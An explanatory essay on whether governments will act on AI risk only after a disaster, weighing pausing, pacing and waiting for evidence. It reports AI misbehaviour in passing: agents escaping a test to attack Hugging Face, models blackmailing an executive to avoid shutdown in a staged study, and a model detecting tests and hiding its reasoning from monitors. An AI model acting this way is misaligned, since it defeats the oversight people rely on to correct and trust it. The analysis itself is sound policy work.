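# Whether society will act on AI risk before a disaster, and the case for stopping or slowing the race

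## The questions in dispute and the terms they use

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of their developers, and many scientists outside the companies, warn that later versions could escape human control or help someone carry out a devastating attack. Public fears are broader, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists extinction, mass unemployment, a loss of human power and AI-driven cyberattacks. The debate over whether to act early, and whether to halt or slow the technology, mostly concerns loss of control and large-scale misuse. Some critics disagree with these priorities. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023,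 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers objected that the call ignored existing misuse of AI and focused on hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### Three questions

People who argue about early action often run three questions together:

- The prediction: will governments and the public wait until an AI system has done visible harm before they take serious measures?
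- The norm: should they wait for such harm?
- The choice of action: should developers stop making more capable systems, slow down by agreement, or press on?

The prediction is about how people and institutions behave, so the history of earlier technologies can be evidence for or against it. That history cannot settle the norm, which is a judgement about how much proof should be required before taking a burdensome measure. The choice of action also depends on factors such as how close rivals are and whether anyone could check that they were keeping an agreement.

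A person can accept the prediction that society will wait for a disaster and reject the norm that it should. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took this position at an AI summit in India in February 2026. NDTV reported his view that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, would jolt world leaders into acting. It quoted him crediting the idea to the head of an AI company, who had told him privately that such a disaster was the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that Russell also called on governments to pull the brakes and spoke of chances to step back through collective action. That appeal would be pointless if he were certain that society would wait, so his prediction is best read as a claim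 about the odds.

Someone who rejects the norm must still choose what action to support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants measures now, before any disaster. He favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Different evidence bears on each of these two objections. Proof that countries could check one another's compliance would make a halt look more feasible, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that the benefits of AI are too great to put off.

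Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also rejects waiting but proposes a different plan. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a pause (a temporary halt) as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. "Stop", "slow down" and "press on" can therefore be stages of one plan as well as competing positions.

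Others want a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the details he changed the figure to 85. He thinks the only sane course is to stop the car. The analogy clearly separates slowing from stopping, but it leaves out other AI developers, and much of the case against stopping rests on what they would do.

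Campaigners also seek a prohibition, which in this debate means a legal ban on building superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Even supporters of the 2025 statement disagree about whether it calls for a ban. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell, who also signed, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

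### The technical terms

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training automatically adjusts those numbers, using large amounts of text and practice tasks, until the outputs improve. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, developers have to test a trained model to find out what it can do. An agent is a model that also takes actions, such as running programs and visiting websites, and works through many steps towards a goal.

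Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It matters to any plan for slowing AI development because it depends on physical chips and data centres, which outsiders might be able to count. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes a suggestion from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that the most advanced efforts might agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

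A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. In March 2023, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" set its threshold at GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By September 2026, OpenAI's most capable model was GPT-6 Astra, and a rule based on GPT-4 would have covered systems far behind the frontier.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing it. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what a malicious person asks. Misalignment is also separate from capability, and much of the present alarm is about the two combined. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 did little damage because their abilities were limited, and that equally misaligned but more capable agents could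 have caused a catastrophe. A small accident can therefore worry one person because of what it suggests about later models, and leave another unmoved because so little happened.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Not all campaigners use this definition. In announcing the 2025 statement, Hardin defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that slightly outperformed every person at two thirds of mental tasks would meet Hardin's definition but not the stricter one, so a legislator drafting a prohibition would have to choose between them.

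Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. The fear is that each round will take less time than the last, until people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies use models to write code that filters data or speeds up the arithmetic on their chips, as they have for years. At the far end, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor would build another. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI is not yet capable of it. In September he had written that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two remarks are consistent only because they refer to different points on the spectrum, and anyone's claim that the process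 has or has not begun likewise depends on which point they mean.

A race is a contest in which each developer or country becomes less cautious for fear that a rival will get there first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American developers as agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone. In July 2026, employees of those companies wrote of "intense competitive pressure" on each company and each country, in a letter that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fear is enough to keep a race going, since a developer that wrongly believes a rival is close will be just as incautious. Amodei also speaks of a "race to the top", which is nearly the reverse, with companies copying one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers.

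### Four meanings of "dangerous system"

The claim that nobody will act until a dangerous system appears changes its meaning with the word "dangerous". People use it for four things.

In one sense, a system is dangerous if tests have shown that it has a capability that could do serious harm, whether or not it has ever misbehaved. A model that can break into a bank's network on request is dangerous in this sense even if it obeys every instruction. US officials acted on this kind of evidence in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that officials found capabilities in GPT-5.6 like those that had earlier led to restrictions on Anthropic, and that OpenAI then had to postpone the model's general release and offer it in tiers with limited access. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls.

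In a laboratory demonstration, researchers set up a situation and watch a model behave badly, for example by cheating on a test or deceiving its overseers. This gives evidence about what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Because the harm stays inside the experiment, a sceptic can still ask whether the model would behave that way elsewhere.

A real incident with little harm affects people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The case began as a laboratory test and ended in another company's systems, so a person could class it as either a laboratory test or a real incident until the agents got out.

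The last meaning is a disaster, with deaths or enormous losses. Speakers who use the term this way rely on analogy or forecasts. Russell's informant used Chernobyl as an analogy. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is a well-placed insider's judgement about systems that did not yet exist, so it should carry less weight than his description of what the agents had already done.

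Politicians tend to mix these kinds of evidence. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of several state AI laws wrote in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and that all of it "should serve as a warning shot". A warning shot is an event caused by AI, short of catastrophe, that makes many people take a larger danger seriously. An event that doesn't change minds is not a warning shot, even if politicians call it one. A fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

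The word "act" is just as vague. If it includes holding back a commercial product, the restrictions on GPT-5.6 already disprove the claim that governments will do nothing before a disaster. If it means passing binding national law, the claim still held in the United States at the end of November 2026, when Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled.

### Who takes part

The main companies in the race are the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. Their leaders take part in the debate about the race while competing in it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The companies' financial interests make such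 statements harder for outsiders to judge. The November essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came out weeks after the company's stock market debut, and its shares rose about 9 per cent that day, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A commercial motive is a reason to check these executives' claims against other evidence, but it does not make the claims false.

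Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba come up in the argument mainly as rivals who might overtake anyone who slowed down. People disagree about how far behind these developers are.

The American and Chinese governments have so far been unenthusiastic about a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump answered Amodei's September proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Both positions could still change. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

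Campaigners include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California long associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Independent academics such as Russell and Häggström argue alongside them. Employees of the AI companies emerged as a separate group in 2026, when more than 1,200 of them signed a letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter asked for neither a stop nor a pause.

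### Timeline

- October 2017: Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues against waiting for a signal that advanced AI is near; MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announces the essay.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 22 October 2025: Scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
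- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, an event that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier", by Willison's dating.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei proposes three steps towards pacing: outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and global coordination.
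- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

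## The case for waiting until the danger can be shown

The serious case for waiting is that governments should have evidence of a definite danger before they impose burdensome restrictions. That evidence may come from tests as well as accidents, and until it exists, governments should gather information and make cheap preparations. Almost nobody in this debate says that governments should do nothing until AI kills people.

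Amodei held roughly this position as recently as early 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a decent chance that much stronger government action would become necessary, but thought it should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and for enough knowledge of the danger to write rules that had some chance of addressing it. These conditions are separate, since a government could be sure that something was wrong and still not know what to forbid.

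### Time bought too early

Amodei did not sign the 2023 call for a pause, as The Indian Express notes, and in September 2026 he wrote that the idea had "made little sense back then". He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. Safety researchers want to understand deception, manipulation, cheating and cyberattacks by AI systems. The models of 2023 were barely capable of these and could not act coherently as agents, so researchers would have had little to study. Amodei likens studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks 2026 is different because researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes a slowdown now could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

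The argument for waiting is strongest if a pause can be used only once. Suppose a six-month halt in 2023 had moved every later model back by six months and changed nothing else. Researchers would have reached the informative models half a year later, with the same work left to do. The halt would have delayed some benefits of AI, but it would not have made the world less safe. An early pause damages safety only if it uses up something people will need later, such as public patience or a lead over rivals. It may well do so, but that claim needs its own evidence.

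Slowing down also gives time for work outside the laboratory. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted some of that time to build up governance, and Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down. An earlier slowdown could have brought that benefit even without a deceptive model to examine.

The amount of time needed for safety research matters even more. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and he does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. If Amodei is right, developers can wait for informative models and still have time to learn from them, but on Lifland's view that wait would leave too little time unless the slowdown that follows is very long.

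Waiting for evidence may leave little time to act, as Amodei's own changes of mind show. In early 2026 he thought the evidence too weak for drastic measures. By September he was warning of a possible botnet takeover within a year. On his estimates, then, possible damage on a huge scale could come well under two years after the evidence seemed too weak for drastic measures. Yet Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. Waiting works only if the government can move quickly once the evidence arrives, and he does not describe a government that can.

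### Rules that fit the wrong thing

The same essay explains well why early legislation can fail. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in ways that threatened humanity. But it did not know exactly what form these risks would take, how best to test for them or what would reduce them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important sources of danger. He also makes a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated economic trade-offs.

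Amodei proposed starting with transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents, and legislators would later use what they learned to write narrower and stricter laws. Anthropic supported bills of this kind in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now says that the risks "are clearly here" and wants the United States to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a release. He still applies his earlier reasoning to harsher measures. He thinks they may be necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he doesn't want to write them yet.

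American officials feared that encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. They imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" through which the government could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, use the case to argue against reflexively restricting a technology. They don't claim that early fears are always wrong, since they also recall that governments accepted wider surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. The encryption case shows that a badly aimed restriction can last for years, but it is weaker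 evidence about a technology whose worst failure might be irreversible.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of over-regulation are minuscule beside those of under-regulation. She adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she also considers a minor harm. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts that AI could kill everyone and still worries about compliance costs, but a weaker one to Amodei's other concern, that a law might miss the real danger while giving everyone the impression that somebody had dealt with it.

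### What a false alarm costs

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. The company published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions over the following months while watching for misuse, and in November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic worked at OpenAI at the time.

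People still bring it up. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) doubted whether to take the company seriously, because "these are the folks" who had worried about a model that now seems quaint. The post allowed that they might be right this time. When Anthropic announced a delay to its next model that November, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* was less patient, calling it a song its writer had been hearing since 2019.

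Both writers also suspect a commercial motive, so it is hard to tell how much of their disbelief comes from GPT-2. They are only two bloggers, and their reaction does not show that any legislator voted differently because of a staged release. "False alarm" may also be the wrong name for the episode, since OpenAI took a precaution under uncertainty that delayed the publication of one model by about nine months. Anyone who warns early enough to be useful will sometimes be wrong. The case for waiting depends on the stronger claim that such errors make people ignore a later warning that is right.

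In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash was inevitable because they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought that by 2025 and 2026, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions, even though the danger was closer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* calls this account of the backlash a false narrative that blames the people who were most worried. Nobody can test whether quieter campaigning would have prevented the backlash, but some would probably have come anyway, because large companies had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

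### Resilience in place of drastic prevention

In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest alternative to early restriction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to remain in control of important decisions. They base their policy on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty.

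Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should pay to reduce the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment before they impose drastic measures. They class it as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurement settled whether it would. An estimate that the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is 10 per cent is different, because further observation is unlikely to remove much of the doubt.

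They think the answer may be zero because an organisation does not hand important decisions to a system that has never proved itself on smaller ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

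They also reject the usual argument from expected value, in which even a small chance of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it. An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of many similar accidents. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, or a precise model of how one would happen, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

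Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protection for institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- groundwork for later policy, including research on risks, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government;
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who want to use AI against attackers;
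- wider access and more competition, including the open release of models.

Everything on the list except wider access should help no matter how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue openness cautiously and be ready to change course. A reviewer in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

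In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" when it restricts conduct because of harms that officials expect but nobody has demonstrated, burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be, especially if a milder measure would work. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders of synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. They think keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands would gain at most a few months, because open models are so close behind the most advanced ones.

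They then explain that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is bad at. This admission damages their case, because if officials cannot manage ordinary policymaking, a society that declines to restrict AI may not build resilience either.

The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Measuring YR4 did not increase the danger, but AI researchers learn about misalignment largely from models that developers keep making more capable, so the danger, if there is one, can grow while the measurements continue. Evidence from the past year also counts against the argument about gradual trust, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during a test, before OpenAI had given them any position of responsibility. *AI is not normal technology* criticises the framework's logic, arguing that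 gradual early impacts do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Its writer still thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, on the ground that the West must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Some people support part of the programme without sharing its optimism. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan take seriously the possibility that automated AI research will be dangerous. They recommend taking "low-regret" measures now. These would have little downside if the risk proved overblown, and would let the government slow AI research later if it proved real.

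### The price of waiting

The best-known objection to waiting comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, supports the advocates of waiting on one point, since early rule-makers do not know what harm they need to prevent. But if they wait until they know more, they may have less power to act on what they know.

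The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, applies similar reasoning to AI and calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared, particularly if capabilities jump suddenly. Collingridge worried about a technology becoming entrenched over years, whereas this dilemma comes from the speed of change and would remain even if no business depended on the next model.

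Agreeing on the response before the evidence comes in could ease both dilemmas. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers pause related work once they hear of the result. They resume only after they have analysed the capability and met set safety thresholds. This still means waiting for evidence, but a failed test is enough, and the response doesn't have to wait for someone to draft a law. The scheme does depend on the tests being able to find the danger.

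Calls for evidence-based AI policy have come from both industry and academia. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled one article "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst", and a group of academics that included Narayanan called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. It also argues that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. The paper holds that the first job of AI regulation is to make sure someone finds the evidence.

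That last recommendation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's call for "evidence-seeking policies" and to Amodei's case for transparency. So the two camps could agree on reporting rules while disagreeing about nearly everything else, and the design of those rules matters a good deal.

### Reporting rules that wait for harm

Current laws mostly require AI incidents to be reported only after they cause harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the regulations as they stood in April 2026. They found that all four categories of "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. By their reading, California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury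 or damage to property. They found one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is when a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls.

In public health, by contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, because there is little time to intervene and the harm may be irreversible. Gomez and colleagues think the same reasoning fits an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. The developer may see the conversation but can't see what the user does afterwards. A health authority could see the outbreak but not the conversation. Developers therefore hold nearly all the early evidence, though they have the least reason to report it.

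The researchers applied eight criteria of their own to ten incidents. They judged that five called for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and they discarded the other three. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, though an attacker could have done a great deal. Aviation authorities routinely investigate near misses like this, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires anyone to report them. Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some differently, but the researchers' reading of the legal triggers does not depend on the sample.

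Amodei's plan was to start with transparency, so that disclosure would show what the risks were in time for better laws. Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, which may help. But if incident reports arrive only after somebody is hurt, they come too late to prevent the first case.

### Can a laboratory result replace an incident?

If governments must see the danger before they act, the safest way to show it to them is in a laboratory. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1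 did so in 80 per cent.

The obvious objection is that the researchers staged the blackmail. They invented the company, put the compromising message where the model would find it and closed off gentler ways for the model to reach its goal. They acknowledged this and reported that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The figure of 96 per cent therefore comes from a scenario built to leave the model few other options, and does not estimate how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. The result does refute the belief that training had made such conduct impossible.

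The team also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Sceptics who say that models merely play along with an obvious drama would expect the opposite. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

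People who know these results still draw different conclusions from them. Narayanan and Kapoor see an engineering problem that safety testing already covers. In early 2026, Amodei listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the observed behaviours of AI systems, but in the same essay he asked for stronger evidence before drastic action. He later said the situation had changed, citing the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to threaten cybersecurity, and then the speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that staged misbehaviour did not persuade at least one influential and well-informed reader as an incident would, though a measured capability partly did.

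Laboratory evidence may also be getting harder to obtain. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When they told the model that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so a clean result is no longer reassuring. It also does not show the danger that advocates of waiting have asked to see. As models get better at spotting tests, more of the evidence will have to come from real incidents.

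## The case against waiting for an incident

People who reject waiting doubt that a convincing incident will come while there is still time to respond, or that governments would respond sensibly if one did. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this case in an October 2017 essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work about as well as a person.

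### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky started from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in questionnaires in a room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three in which nobody knew what was going on, and some were with two actors. According to Macmillan's textbook account, the actors glanced up at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

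According to Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75 per cent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups of three. One of the ten students seated with the actors reported it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers as saying that the other nine stayed for the full six minutes while the room filled with smoke.

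If three people each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one of them would report it about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the actual groups of three, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time, so being in a group had a larger effect than the comparison with 75 per cent suggests.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is privately unsure, tries to look calm, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky mainly blames embarrassment. He thinks people mistake a fear of looking foolish for doubt about the fire. The students themselves gave different reasons. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes the researchers' report that those who stayed put had decided the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer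 honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

The experiment was small, with eight groups of three students and another ten students placed with actors, and later research limits what it can show. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis in which other bystanders made less difference when people saw the situation as dangerous. Skeptoid, a podcast, describes a study of video recordings of real conflicts in which someone stepped in about 90 per cent of the time, and most often when the most bystanders were present. A street fight is easy to recognize, but smoke from a vent might be steam, so the experiment is a better guide to ambiguous dangers than to obvious ones. Yudkowsky's case depends on the danger from AI remaining ambiguous.

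### Why Yudkowsky expects no agreed sign

Most fire alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm. Yudkowsky argues that people leave when the alarm rings because it lets them do so without embarrassment. Anyone who proposes to start work on AI safety "later" is assuming that there will be a similar signal when it is time to start, but he gives several reasons to think there won't be one.

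Even the people who build a technology often cannot tell that it is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Outsiders find it even harder to tell, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most researchers aren't on that team.

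Researchers also cannot judge how close they are to advanced AI by how hard their work feels. Better tools soon make last year's problems easy, but researchers at the frontier then move on to harder ones, so an engineer who waits for the work to feel easy will still be waiting when the last problem is solved.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI were based on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey, led by Grace, of 352 researchers, in which the typical forecast was 121 years for machines to do every occupation but 44 years for them to do every task. This gap is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the group asked about occupations had first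 estimated when machines would do several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.

Finally, people can always explain an achievement away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky expected people to make the same argument after every later advance, up to AGI itself.

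He also proposed what he called the law of continued failure for institutions. If a country protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords and does nothing to fix this weakness, the theft of a hundred million passwords will not make it competent. A country able to respond well to the theft would probably have fixed the passwords already. Similarly, authorities that dismiss a danger thirty years off will probably mishandle an uncertain sign that it is five years off. The argument is a good reason to be pessimistic about thoroughly incompetent institutions. It is weaker where officials understand a problem and lack only the political support to deal with it, since a shock can supply that support.

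Yudkowsky predicted in the essay that people would never be able to voice alarm without fear of looking foolish, but by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were voicing it in public. His prediction that nobody would agree on how much time was left has held up much better. The essay was mainly about whether to start alignment research, which cost a few million dollars and restricted nobody. Uncertainty is a poor reason to delay something so cheap. A halt to AI development would cost far more, so the lack of a fire alarm can justify one only if someone also shows that the danger is large enough.

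### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks he misunderstands fire alarms, which people often ignore. She notes that in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals. Grace is not sure how well the evidence supports that explanation for the deaths.

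She thinks that when alarms do work, they work in several ways. They wake sleeping people, and they give a cautious person something to point to besides a personal hunch. In a school or dormitory, they also mean that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. None of this requires everyone to change their minds at the same moment.

In her account, groups usually recognize a danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, a third gets up to look, and the worry grows or fades. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She notes that concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA spread from a few worried scientists, with no alarm that she knows of. She also doubts that the groups in the experiment were clearly wrong, since there was no fire.

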